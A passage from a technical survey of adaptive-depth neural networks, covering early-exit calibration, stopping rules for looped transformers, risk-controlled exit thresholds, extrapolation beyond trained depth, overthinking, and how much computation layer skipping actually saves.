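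A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the images where its top probability is 70%. Neural networks are often overconfident, so many researchers have tried to improve early exits by calibrating each one. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities.

Suppose the first exit is 60% confident about 200 images and gets 120 of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. Half of the images are too blurred for any layer to do better than 60%. On the other half, the last exit would get 95% right. Continuing is worthwhile only for the clearer images, but a confidence threshold treats all 200 the same.

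Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) generalize this argument in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*. If every exit output the true class probabilities for each input, all the exits would be identical and only the first would be worth keeping. Later exits are useful because earlier ones lack some information, and calibrating an exit doesn't show how much the later ones would add. Kubaty and colleagues call an input futile if no exit classifies it correctly. A calibrated network correctly assigns such inputs low confidence, so it runs them through every layer with no gain in accuracy.

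Kubaty and colleagues define the right stopping decision in hindsight. The network should stop at an exit if its answer there is correct or if every later exit's answer is wrong. They freeze the trained network and use held-out images to train a small predictor of this decision for each exit. Each predictor takes as input the probabilities of its exit's top five classes and the probabilities that earlier exits gave those classes. In a ResNet-34, the predictors add about 0.001% to the computation.

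On CIFAR100, with a quarter of the full computation, the image classifier MSDNet scored 71.4% with plain confidence thresholds, 71.9% after calibration and 73.3% with the predictors. With three-quarters of the computation, the three methods were within about 0.1 points of one another. On ImageNet, the predictors beat calibration by at most 0.8 points in the two networks tested, and calibration slightly lowered accuracy when computation was most limited. The predictors' accuracy gains were modest, and their confidence was much less well calibrated. In MSDNet, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.15 with the predictors, compared with 0.02 after calibration.

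Kubaty and colleagues also made the intermediate exits of a calibrated MSDNet overconfident by multiplying their temperatures by 0.3. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and computation, possibly because a low temperature makes the top probability behave more like a margin. A top probability of 0.50 rises only to 0.52 when one other class has 0.49, but to more than 0.999 when fifty other classes have 0.01 each.

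The predictor accounts for all later exits, which avoids the mistake of relying only on the next one. But its target is the same whether the correct answer would come at the next exit or ten exits later, so it doesn't reflect how much computation reaching that answer would take. Kubaty and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

### Training the states separately from the stopping rule

A stopping rule can only choose among the predictions that training has produced. Popescu and colleagues distinguish the *trajectory*, the sequence of hidden states over the loops, from a *readout*, any rule that picks a stopping point from that sequence. Training shapes the trajectory. A gate trained as in PonderNet both picks the stopping point and helps shape the trajectory, because its stopping probabilities also weight the training loss.

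To separate the jobs, they trained looped transformers without a gate, giving each loop a fixed weight in the loss. The models learned to evaluate expressions with up to ten operations, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The looped block had four layers, and the input didn't include the length of the expression. One version weighted six loops equally. Another favoured early loops, with weights of about 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17. After training, they added simple stopping signals and chose the thresholds on separate data.

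This table shows the average number of loops needed to reach each level of accuracy, over three training runs. A dash means that the models never reached it:

| Loss weights or prior | Training and stopping rule | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Fixed weights, same depth for every input | 4.50 | 6.00 | – |
| Equal | Fixed weights, margin | 2.19 | 2.66 | – |
| Equal | Linear gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | – |
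| Equal | Two-layer gate | 4.30 | – | – |
| Early loops favoured | Fixed weights, same depth for every input | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Early loops favoured | Fixed weights, margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Early loops favoured | Linear gate | 2.80 | – | – |
| Early loops favoured | Two-layer gate | 3.58 | – | – |

The margin rule needed at most about half as many loops as the gates, even though Popescu and colleagues ran the gates at their best regularisation setting. With weights that favoured early loops, the network without a gate did better than the gated ones even when every expression ran to the same depth. But favouring early loops too strongly damaged the later states and lowered the best accuracy the model could reach.

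The gates learned to give harder expressions a higher probability of stopping late. But when Popescu and colleagues read off the prediction at every loop, the gated networks' predictions were often less accurate, so there was less to gain from choosing well when to stop.

A gate might also do badly because it is too simple to learn a good stopping rule. Researchers tested this by freezing trained networks and fitting new gates, which could no longer affect the hidden states. On a network trained with fixed weights, the new gates came close to full accuracy at a much lower average depth. On a network trained together with a gate, a new gate did no better than the original. Because the same kind of gate worked on the first network, the failure on the second comes mostly from its hidden states. New gates trained on the gain from one more loop, as in Ouro's second stage, tended to stop later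 than PonderNet-style gates and did no better.

The experiment is convincing about this task, but the task is small. In one run, a top-probability rule kept 100% accuracy with an average of 1.26 loops, so at least 74% of the expressions must have stopped after the first loop. On a parity task with up to 40 bits, all the methods reached about 99% accuracy, and the gap in loops was narrower, with simple signals using 1.2 to 1.3 and gates using 1.4 to 2.4.

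For Ouro, whose training they couldn't change, Popescu and colleagues compared the trained gate with the best simple signal on six multiple-choice tests and two model sizes. The results were close to a draw. In three of the 12 comparisons, the signal was more accurate with fewer loops. On HellaSwag, for example, the smaller model scored 72.9% with 3.13 loops using movement as the signal and 72.8% with 3.94 using the gate. In three other comparisons, the gate was at least as accurate with fewer loops. In the remaining six, the more accurate method used more loops. On OpenBookQA, for example, the larger model scored 43.4% with 3.78 loops using the gate and 41.6% with 2.63 using a signal. Many differences in accuracy were a few tenths of a point in a single run, and choosing the best of several signals for each test gave the signals some advantage.

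No signal was best everywhere. On the arithmetic task, entropy and margin ranked expressions almost perfectly by number of operations, with correlations of 0.98 or more. Movement's correlations were only 0.35 and 0.69 under the two sets of weights. But in Ouro, the similarity between successive hidden states was the best simple signal in seven of the 12 comparisons.

Popescu and colleagues also looked at running times. On arithmetic, the top-probability rule cut the average from six loops to 1.26, but the network ran only 1.36 times as fast, because the small block accounts for only part of the total time. A movement rule stopped after 5.80 loops on average and was slower than using no rule. The gate made the smaller Ouro model an estimated 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast. On ARC-Easy, it reduced the time per question from 170.9 to 108.0 milliseconds, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.4%. The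 Ouro times are almost exactly proportional to the number of loops, so they seem to leave out the time needed to compute the signals.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A confidence of 0.9 can go with different error rates in different networks, so users choose the threshold on held-out data. Trying many thresholds and taking the loosest one whose average loss is acceptable tends to pick one that looks acceptable only by luck. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, point out that the true loss can then exceed the limit, possibly with high probability.

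In CALM, Schuster and colleagues use a statistical test instead. The user sets a tolerance δ for the average loss and an accepted failure rate ε, such as 5%. The loss can be the difference between the early-exit output and the full model's output, which needs no correct answers, or the increase in error compared with human-written references. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and works down. For each one, it runs the model on n held-out prompts, computes the average loss Ê and, if Ê is below δ, calculates

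p = exp(−2n(δ − Ê)²).

This is an upper limit on the chance of seeing such a low average if the true average loss were above δ. If p is at most ε, the threshold passes and the procedure tries the next one. At the first failure it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed. If none passes, the model always runs all its layers. Here is an example with 500 prompts, a tolerance of 0.10 and ε = 0.05:

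| Threshold | Average loss | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.0003 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 0.020 | 0.002 | Pass |
| 0.85 | 0.040 | 0.03 | Pass |
| 0.80 | 0.060 | 0.20 | Fail |

The model uses a threshold of 0.85. The average loss at 0.80 was also well below 0.10, but 500 prompts are too few to rule out chance. With 5,000 prompts and the same average, 0.80 would pass easily. Testing thresholds in a fixed order keeps the chance of error from growing with each test. The procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if it wrongly passes the first unsafe one it tests, which happens at most 5% of the time. Schuster and colleagues use a sharper formula for p that allows slightly looser thresholds.

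The guarantee holds for any stopping signal, so a poor signal wastes computation but doesn't break the limit on the loss. On news summaries with a tolerance of 0.1, CALM used on average 5.73 of its eight decoder layers with the margin between the top two probabilities as the signal, 7.16 with a small trained classifier, and all eight with the similarity between successive hidden states.

The reduction in depth also depends on the choice of loss. *Fast yet Safe* (2024) applies risk control to early exits and reports the reduction in average exit depth at several tolerances. It used top probability averaged over the image as the signal. At a tolerance of 0.01, the reduction was 63.3% with a loss based on how well predicted regions overlap, but only 3.9% with a loss based on miscoverage. The reduction with the miscoverage loss rose to 37.4% at a tolerance of 0.1. Using margin or entropy as the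 signal instead changed these figures by at most about three percentage points.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues extend the method to several settings at once, such as an exit threshold and the number of input tokens to drop. They use part of the held-out data to find the combinations with the best trade-offs, then test only those on the rest.

All of these guarantees apply to an average. An average loss of 0.05 could mean that every summary differs slightly from the full model's or that one in twenty is completely wrong, and the test can't distinguish the two cases. A rare kind of prompt could fail every time without pushing the average over the limit. The 95% applies to the calibration as a whole, not to single prompts. If many users each calibrated on their own random sample, at most about 5% of them would get a threshold that was too loose, and those users would have no way of knowing.

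The mathematics also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the held-out ones. Suppose the loss is 0.02 on easy prompts and 0.80 on hard ones, and 5% of the held-out prompts are hard. The average loss is 0.059, below a tolerance of 0.10. If the share of hard prompts later rises to 40%, the same threshold gives an average loss of 0.33. If the new prompts have no reference answers, a user can detect the increase only by running the full model on some of them and comparing the outputs.

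## Can extra steps solve harder problems, and can they do harm?

Stopping rules save computation on problems that a network can already solve. Running a looped network for more loops than in training might be more valuable, because it could let the network solve problems harder than any in its training data. A person who has learned to solve small mazes can solve a large one by applying the same method for longer. Similarly, if training on easy problems gives the looped block a step that works at any stage, extra loops should let the network solve harder problems.

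### Small problems in training, larger ones in use

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) tested this with convolutional networks that repeat a block of four layers. In one task, prefix sums, the network marks each position of a bit string with 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even, so 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. The other tasks were finding the shortest path through a maze and choosing the best move in a chess puzzle.

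| Task | Training problems | Test problems | Effect of extra iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 32 bits | 40 and 44 bits | Accuracy on 40 bits rose from about 25–35% to over 90% |
| Mazes | 9 × 9 | 13 × 13 | Accuracy rose from about half to over 70% |
| Chess | 600,000 easier puzzles | 100,000 harder puzzles | A small gain |

Ordinary networks with separate layers didn't benefit from depth in this way. Among those with up to 528 layers, the best solved only 53% of the 40-bit strings and 27% of the 44-bit ones.

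The intermediate predictions also look like those of a step-by-step method. On a 40-bit string, the first bits settled first and the last ones settled only in the final iteration. In one maze, however, the network had the exact path at iteration 7 but some wrong pixels at iteration 9. Schwarzschild and colleagues scored each problem at the iteration where the network was most confident, which hides some of the errors that later iterations introduce.

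### Re-reading the problem

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, tested the earlier design on much larger problems. After training on 32-bit strings with at most 30 iterations, it solved none of the 512-bit test strings. The researchers made two changes.

The first, called recall, gives the block the original problem again at every iteration. If φₙ is the state after n iterations, r is the block and x is the problem, the update changes from

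φₙ = r(φₙ₋₁) to φₙ = r(φₙ₋₁, x).

Without recall, the network can't recover any detail of the problem that its state has lost. If each iteration kept 99% of some detail, only 13% would remain after 200 iterations.

The second change, progressive training, keeps the network from learning steps that work only at a particular iteration. Training runs the block a random number of times and treats the result as a new starting point. The network must then reach the solution in a random number of further iterations, and only these further iterations are used to update the weights. Since the number of earlier iterations varies, the block has to learn a step that improves any partial solution.

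With both changes, the networks solved 97% of the 512-bit strings after about 200 iterations. They couldn't have done this in 30 iterations, because each layer passes information only one position along the string. A block with recall has five layers, so information from the first bit needs about 100 iterations to reach the last.

After training on 9 × 9 mazes, the networks with both recall and progressive training solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes, compared with 83% for those with recall alone. Networks without recall failed. The networks with both also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 × 201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. On chess puzzles, the improvement was only about 4%.

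Bansal and colleagues also ran a network for 50 iterations on one maze, then kept its state but replaced the recalled input with a different maze. The network went on to solve the new maze. When they replaced a finished state with zeros, the network rebuilt the solution from the input. In networks with recall, the state changed less and less from one iteration to the next, while in networks without recall the changes grew explosively. A state that the block no longer changes is called a *fixed point*.

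A network that reaches the right fixed point needs a stopping rule only to save computation, since running longer doesn't hurt its accuracy. But training a network to be fast may make it less likely to reach that point. In a preliminary test, Bansal and colleagues penalized running time, with the same purpose as ACT's ponder cost. The resulting networks solved 72% of the 512-bit strings. They also solved 94% of the 33 × 33 mazes but none of the 59 × 59 ones.

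Mazes can also be harder in ways other than size. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) found that these networks can learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. More varied training data fixed some failures but didn't help the networks solve harder problems.

### Looped transformers past their trained depth

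Repeating layers also helps transformers combine facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. An ordinary transformer may store the fact that Lennon's spouse is Ono only in early layers, which have already run by the time it has found Lennon. A looped transformer runs those layers again, so it can still retrieve the fact.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extra steps help models chain facts, using invented facts, some of which never appeared in a chain during training. A four-layer block run twice learned to chain the facts never chained in training, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer never did. With extra loops, looped models also followed longer chains than any in their training data, especially if training had used a random number of loops. They still failed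 on very long chains, because too many loops made their predictions worse.

Whether a model learns a reusable step also depends partly on chance. In the binary addition experiments of *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, some training runs produced models that could add much longer numbers than those in training, while other runs of the same design produced models whose accuracy collapsed on numbers only slightly longer.

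Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, show mathematically why extra loops can help at first and then do harm. They study graph connectivity with a simplified attention block that triples the reach of its information with every loop. An ideal block would spread information only within each connected part of the graph. But a block trained for a fixed number of loops has to answer before the information has fully spread. It lowers its average error by mixing in a little of a uniform answer, in which every pair of points looks equally connected. After t loops, the share of the graph's own signal that remains is

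γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2),

where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the graph consists of two separate halves of equal size. Once information has spread through each half, these are the model's scores for two points in different halves, which should be zero:

| Loops | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of signal remaining | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Score for an unconnected pair | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.95 |

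If any score above 0.5 counts as a connection, false connections appear from the fifth loop on. The model also fails with too few loops, because information hasn't yet reached the far ends of the graph. In one experiment, a block trained with three loops on paths of four points solved paths of 16 points perfectly with six loops, but failed with fewer or more. Training with more loops brings γ closer to 1 and widens the range of loop counts that work.

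In language models, this range often ends near the trained depth. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro generally performs best around four loops, its trained maximum, and gets worse with more. The models in *ARLoop* (2026) also stopped improving at predicting text after four loops, the most they had used in training. *UpLoop* (2026) reports a small exception: a model trained with up to three loops raised its average score from 58.07 to 58.55 with a fourth. A model trained with four loops scored 58.70.

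Huginn's gains up to 32 loops are a different case because it trained with random loop counts, and as Le and colleagues point out, only a test beyond the depths used in training shows extrapolation. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) also distinguishes Huginn, which receives the prompt again at every loop, as in Bansal and colleagues' recall, from Ouro, which receives it only once. This difference may contribute to Ouro's decline, but the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

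Preventing the decline doesn't necessarily make extra loops useful. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers*, froze looped models and added small networks that adjust the size and direction of each loop's update, along with a cap on its length. This table shows accuracy on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, for LoopVL, a looped model that takes images and text:

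| Block applications | 8 (default) | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3% | 56.8% | 14.7% |
| Ordinary finetuning | 74.7% | 73.0% | 65.9% |
| Added control of updates | 74.4% | 74.0% | 72.6% |

The added networks prevented the collapse, and ordinary finetuning prevented much of it. But neither version scored higher with more computation, and the original model at its default depth was still the best. Extra loops can also fail to help even when a model seems to use them sensibly. ANIRA ran more loops on larger problems of unseen sizes but still got them wrong.

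### Correct answers that image classifiers lose

Overthinking also occurs within the trained depth, in ordinary networks that have no loops. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, froze trained image classifiers and added six internal classifiers to each. In their main example, a VGG-16 network sorted small photographs into 200 classes and got 59% right. The table shows where each photograph first received a correct prediction:

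| Share of computation used | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correct here | 24% | 15% | 14% | 6% | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| First correct here, but wrong at the end | 3% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 3% | 1% | – |

The second row adds up to 75%, so an oracle that stopped at the first correct prediction would score 16 points more than the full network and use 43% less computation. The other 25% of the photographs never received a correct prediction. Across all the networks tested, perfect stopping would raise accuracy by an average of 4 points on CIFAR10, 13 on CIFAR100 and 14 on the 200-class set. It would reduce computation by 73%, 55% and 40%, respectively.

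Kaya and colleagues recovered little of the lost accuracy by stopping the frozen VGG-16 network at its first confident prediction. The best score with this rule was 60.4%, a gain of about two of the possible 16 points. Always stopping at the sixth internal classifier gave 59.3%. Correct predictions that later layers made wrong had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct predictions, so the rule usually let those photographs continue to later layers.

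### Second loops that spoil correct tokens

Fu, You and colleagues (2025), in *Think-at-Hard*, measured the same effect in a looped language model. They finetuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to work like Ouro with two loops, and compared its top prediction after each loop with the actual next token:

| | Right after loop 2 | Wrong after loop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right after loop 1 | 71.0% | 2.1% |
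| Wrong after loop 1 | 8.7% | 18.2% |

The second loop corrected about four tokens for every one it made wrong, raising accuracy from 73.1% to 79.7%. An oracle that ran the second loop only on tokens the first loop got wrong would reach 81.8%.

When the model writes its own solution, there is no true next token to check against, so for these tests the oracle ran the second loop wherever the model's prediction differed from that of a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 40.6% to 47.9%. Some of this gain may come from the larger model's knowledge, because the differences indirectly indicate which tokens are wrong.

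Fu and colleagues then built TaH, a model that makes this choice itself. A small decider network sends about 7% of tokens through a second loop, which has some extra weights. Words such as "But" and "So", which can change the direction of an argument, go through it most often. TaH averaged 51.3% on nine tests, compared with 47.5% for ordinary finetuning and 46.9% for an Ouro-style model that looped every token.

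When Fu and colleagues switched off TaH's second loop, the model scored 49.6% and kept more than half of its gain over ordinary finetuning. Their training had therefore also improved the first pass, so avoiding spoiled tokens explains only part of the result. *LoopMTP* (2026) addresses the same problem by training a looped model to predict several future tokens.

### Telling the causes apart

A looped network can lose a correct answer because its repeated step doesn't settle at a good fixed point. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, found two forms of this failure in small transformers that add four-digit numbers. Which form occurred depended on where the network normalises its state (rescales it to a standard size). If it normalises only the input to each layer's computation, the state can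 grow with every loop until the predictions collapse. Normalising the state itself keeps it bounded, but it can still settle where the answers are wrong.

An experimenter can test for this cause by running the network well past its trained depth, measuring how far the state moves in each loop, and repeating the run from different starting states. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) found that networks did better on harder problems if they reached the same final state from any starting state. Results improved when training encouraged this and worsened when training discouraged it. But a network can reach the same wrong state every time, so the experimenter also has to check the answers.

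A stronger test changes the step and leaves the rest of the network alone. If the correct answer survives when each loop moves the state less far, the original steps were too large. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Direction, Wrong Step*, did this for single updates in Huginn and Ouro. Suppose that moving a fraction a of the way changes the support for the right answer by

0.4a − 0.6a².

The full step lowers support by 0.2, but a quarter step raises it by about 0.06. Guo and colleagues selected harmful updates that had started in a helpful direction, and a quarter step turned 72 to 83% of them into improvements. They measured this immediately after the update, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit would last through further loops.

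Yang, Han and colleagues instead change the training so that each loop shrinks small differences between states. If each loop multiplies a difference by 0.9, 12% of it remains after 20 loops, while a factor of 1.1 makes it almost seven times as large. With this training, Ouro's score on school mathematics fell by 8.26% from its peak after eight loops, compared with 20.47% without it. Instability therefore seems to cause at least part of the decline.

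In some tasks, the model's state shouldn't settle. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that a model simulating a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes by fixed rules, has to produce a new state at every step. A method designed to help networks reach fixed points still helped such a model run reliably to a depth of 60, so keeping errors small can be useful even when the state must keep changing.

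In Kaya and colleagues' classifiers, later layers may overwrite a correct answer because of something they detect in the input. These classifiers don't repeat a step, so a failure to settle can't explain the lost answers. The clearest example is a network with a backdoor, a hidden rule planted during training. The rule made the network label almost any image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the sixth 38%, and the final layer 12%.

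Removing a layer's contribution can test whether that layer overwrites a better answer from earlier layers. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) did this with language models whose prompts contained examples with false answers. These models often gave better answers at an intermediate layer than at the final one. Switching off only the late attention heads restored almost as much accuracy as leaving out the late layers entirely, while switching off the late MLPs had much less effect. So the late heads, which attend to the false examples, seem to cause most of the loss of accuracy.

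The earlier answer may also have been right by luck. If a network can't tell which of two classes is correct for 100 photographs, and its early and final predictions are independent coin flips, its prediction will change from right to wrong on about 25 of them, which will look like overthinking.

An experimenter can test for luck by using one network to select the 25 apparently spoiled photographs, then testing a second network, trained from a different random start, on the same photographs. If the first network was lucky, the second network's early and final predictions will each be right on about half of them. If later layers reliably overwrite a correct answer, the early predictions will again be right and the final ones wrong. For a language model, shuffling the answer options, as Štefánik and colleagues did, takes less compute.

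The results of Kaya and colleagues and those of Fu and colleagues could both be due to luck. Kaya and colleagues found 46 photographs that only the first internal classifier got right. The other classifiers all got the same 2,500 or so of the 10,000 test photographs wrong. If the first classifier had guessed at random among the 200 classes on those photographs, it would have got about 13 right. If it had guessed among the 50 or so most plausible classes, it would have got about 50 right.

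Chance could also explain the 2.1% of tokens that the second loop changed from right to wrong in Fu and colleagues' experiment. If two words were equally likely on 8.4% of tokens, and each loop picked between them independently, a quarter of those tokens, or 2.1% of the total, would go from right to wrong. Another 2.1% would go from wrong to right by chance, so at least 6.6 of the 8.7 percentage points of corrections would still be real improvements.

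## How much computation does variable depth save in practice?

Suppose a 24-layer model with early exits runs 12 layers per token on average and answers 70% of questions correctly, compared with 71% when it runs all 24. The exits save about half the computation and lose one percentage point of accuracy, but their benefit depends on how well an ordinary 12-layer model trained on the same data would do. If that model also scores 70%, the exits have gained nothing, and the smaller model needs about half the memory and no stopping rule. If it scores 66%, variable depth adds four points of accuracy for about the same computation.

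A fair test therefore compares the accuracy of a variable-depth network with that of a smaller, equally well-trained fixed-depth network that uses the same amount of computation. The comparison has to include measured running time as well as FLOPs, because skipping arithmetic doesn't always make a network faster. Many published savings come from easier comparisons, such as with the same network at full depth or with other ways of skipping layers.

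### Two studies of learned skipping

In *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, Lawson and Aitchison (2025) found that their layer-skipping models had no benefit over smaller ones. They trained 12-layer transformers in which a token can skip layers in the middle, where earlier research had found the most redundancy. Each layer in the first half adds a number, which can be zero, to a running total for the token. When the total reaches 1, the token jumps to the mirror-image position in the second half. For example, a token whose total reaches 1 after four layers skips the middle four and runs the last four. Without a penalty, the models skipped almost nothing, so the researchers added one that pushed them towards a chosen amount of skipping.

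Lawson and Aitchison compared models that skip layers with ordinary models of 2 to 12 layers, all trained in the same way on about ten billion tokens. At equal FLOPs, the skipping models predicted text no better than ordinary models with fewer layers. The comparison even favoured skipping, because it assumed that skipping a layer saved all of that layer's computation, while the actual code did about as much computation as an ordinary model. But the models were only about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and the study tested one design. Figliolia and Millidge's models, which skip a layer when its predicted effect is small, matched full-depth models trained with the same computation.

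*What Layers When* (Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) reports that a method called GateSkip saves up to 15% of computation on written reasoning while keeping more than 90% of the baseline accuracy. The method adds gates to pretrained Llama models and finetunes the whole model, training the gates to shrink each layer's contribution. When the model runs, each layer processes only the tokens with the highest gate values.

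That baseline is GateSkip's own score without skipping. A one-billion-parameter Llama with GateSkip averaged 23.5% on two reasoning tests without skipping and 22.1% with 15% of the computation saved, so it kept 94% of its score. But the same Llama without gates scored 31.0%. GateSkip kept only 71% of that score, and most of the loss came from adding the gates. For a three-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, GateSkip training raised the score from 36.5% to 49.0% before any skipping. Saving 45% of the computation then lowered it by 14 points to 35.0%, close to the original model's score.

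The other methods in the comparison did much worse. At 15% savings, the best of them scored 11.6%, and skipping tokens at random scored 1.7%. This is good evidence that GateSkip chooses what to skip better than they do. It doesn't show that skipping is better than using a smaller model, because Laitenberger and colleagues didn't train smaller ordinary models for comparison. The two studies are therefore compatible.

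GateSkip also saved less time than computation. On a fast text-generation system, a run took 607 seconds with 5% of tokens skipped at each layer, 560 with 25%, and 522 with 50%. Skipping 50% of tokens instead of 5% cut the time by only 14%.

### Exits in models that nobody trained to exit

Wei and colleagues measured how many layers ordinary language models can skip with no extra training. Their oracle compares the token scores at each layer with those at the last layer, and lets a token exit once the two are similar enough. For each model and test, they looked for the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than about five percentage points. The table shows the results on MMLU, along with the layers skipped on school mathematics (GSM8K):

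| Model | MMLU accuracy, all layers | MMLU accuracy, oracle exits | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K | Suitability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41% | 38% | 4.69% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama3-8B | 54% | 52% | 0.18% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama4-Scout | 76% | 73% | 0.32% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 39% | 0.10% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
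| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% | 69% | 7.26% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

Llama2-7B has 32 layers, so skipping 4.69% of them saves about one and a half layers per token. Llama3-8B skipped 0.18%, or about one layer every 17 tokens. Every model in the table skipped less than a tenth of its layers.

The last column is a score that Wei and colleagues devised to summarise how well a model suits early exit. For each layer, they combine the skip ratio w with the similarity S, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as

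S^α × w^(1−α),

where α sets the balance between the two, and then average over the layers. With α = 0.5, an exit halfway through the network with a similarity of 0.72 gets √(0.72 × 0.5) = 0.6. The score isn't the share of layers a model can skip, as Llama2-7B's 0.52 and 4.69% show.

Over a larger set of models, Wei and colleagues found that newer generations tend to score lower. They suggest that better training leaves fewer redundant layers. In Pythia-12B, for example, the middle layers' predictions became less like the final ones as training continued. But Qwen3-8B scores well above the older Qwen2-7B, and GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest models, scores highest of all. GPT-OSS-20B is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the parameters, and Wei and colleagues found that such models are generally less suited to early exit.

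Each test used only 100 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and a five-point drop means five fewer correct answers. Qwen2-7B's 24% on MMLU is about what guessing would give.

These results don't limit what other exit methods can save. Requiring similar scores across the whole vocabulary is strict, because an exit may need only the right top token. In the LayerSkip coding example, an oracle that needed only the right token could have skipped 27% of the layers in the original Llama 7B. Training can also make early predictions much better, as it did in LayerSkip.

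A small trained converter can greatly improve the predictions read from a model's middle layers without changing the model. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) applied a model's own output step at layer 12 of 24, as Wei and colleagues did at every layer. Kaplan counted the resulting token as acceptable if it was among the likeliest tokens that together had 90% of the full model's probability. At most 1.4% of the tokens were acceptable. Adding a single fitted matrix before the output step, as in the tuned lens, raised this to between 61% and 78%.

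### Acceptable tokens and wrong answers

Kaplan used these converters to build early exits for three language models, with a probability threshold at the middle layer. For each kind of text, Kaplan chose the lowest threshold at which 90% of the early tokens were acceptable. In a 28-layer Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 96% of tokens could exit halfway in arithmetic word problems, 67% in fact extraction from news passages, 22% in explanations of everyday topics, and 8% in explanations of the same topics in Chinese.

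The right threshold ranged from 0.30 for arithmetic to 0.98 for Chinese. A service that gets unpredictable requests has to use 0.98 for all of them, which lowers the exit rate on arithmetic from 96% to 50%. A service that handles only one kind of request can save much more computation by using the threshold for that kind.

But on arithmetic, where Kaplan could check the answers, the exits did serious damage. This table shows how many of 60 new problems each model solved with exits at about half depth:

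| Model | All layers | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 28 | 40 |

These thresholds are much stricter than the 0.30 that was enough for the smallest model under the token measure. At a threshold of 0.7, the 7-billion-parameter model solved only a fifth of the problems, although 87% of its early tokens were acceptable, the highest rate for any kind of text. When given a problem about the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, the model began with a plausible explanation, then wrote "Miles: 1000" and started repeating itself.

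A solution has about 200 tokens, and perhaps five of them determine the answer. Getting those five wrong hardly changes an average over all 200. The measure is also most lenient just before a digit, where the full model may assign substantial probability to several digits. Kaplan's high exit rates therefore differ from the tiny savings of Wei and colleagues partly because the two define success differently, since Wei and colleagues limited the loss of correct answers. Kaplan points out that a wrong date or name in an explanation could go unnoticed in the same way.

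### The cost of deciding to exit

Like CALM, Kaplan's models have to score the whole vocabulary to determine whether to exit. Kaplan reports that this step takes as much computation as 9.2 layers in the model with half a billion parameters, 5.0 layers in the one with 1.5 billion, and 2.4 layers in the one with 7 billion. The step is equivalent to more layers in small models because their layers are narrower but their vocabulary is about as large.

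A token that exits early needs this step anyway to produce its output. A token that fails the test needs it twice, once at the exit and once at the end. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an exit at layer 14 of 28 saves 14 layers, and a failed test costs an extra five. If a share e of the tokens exits, the model saves computation only when

14e > 5(1 − e),

which means that e has to exceed 26%. At the thresholds Kaplan chose for each kind of text, both the English and the Chinese explanations fall below this, so the exits would add computation.

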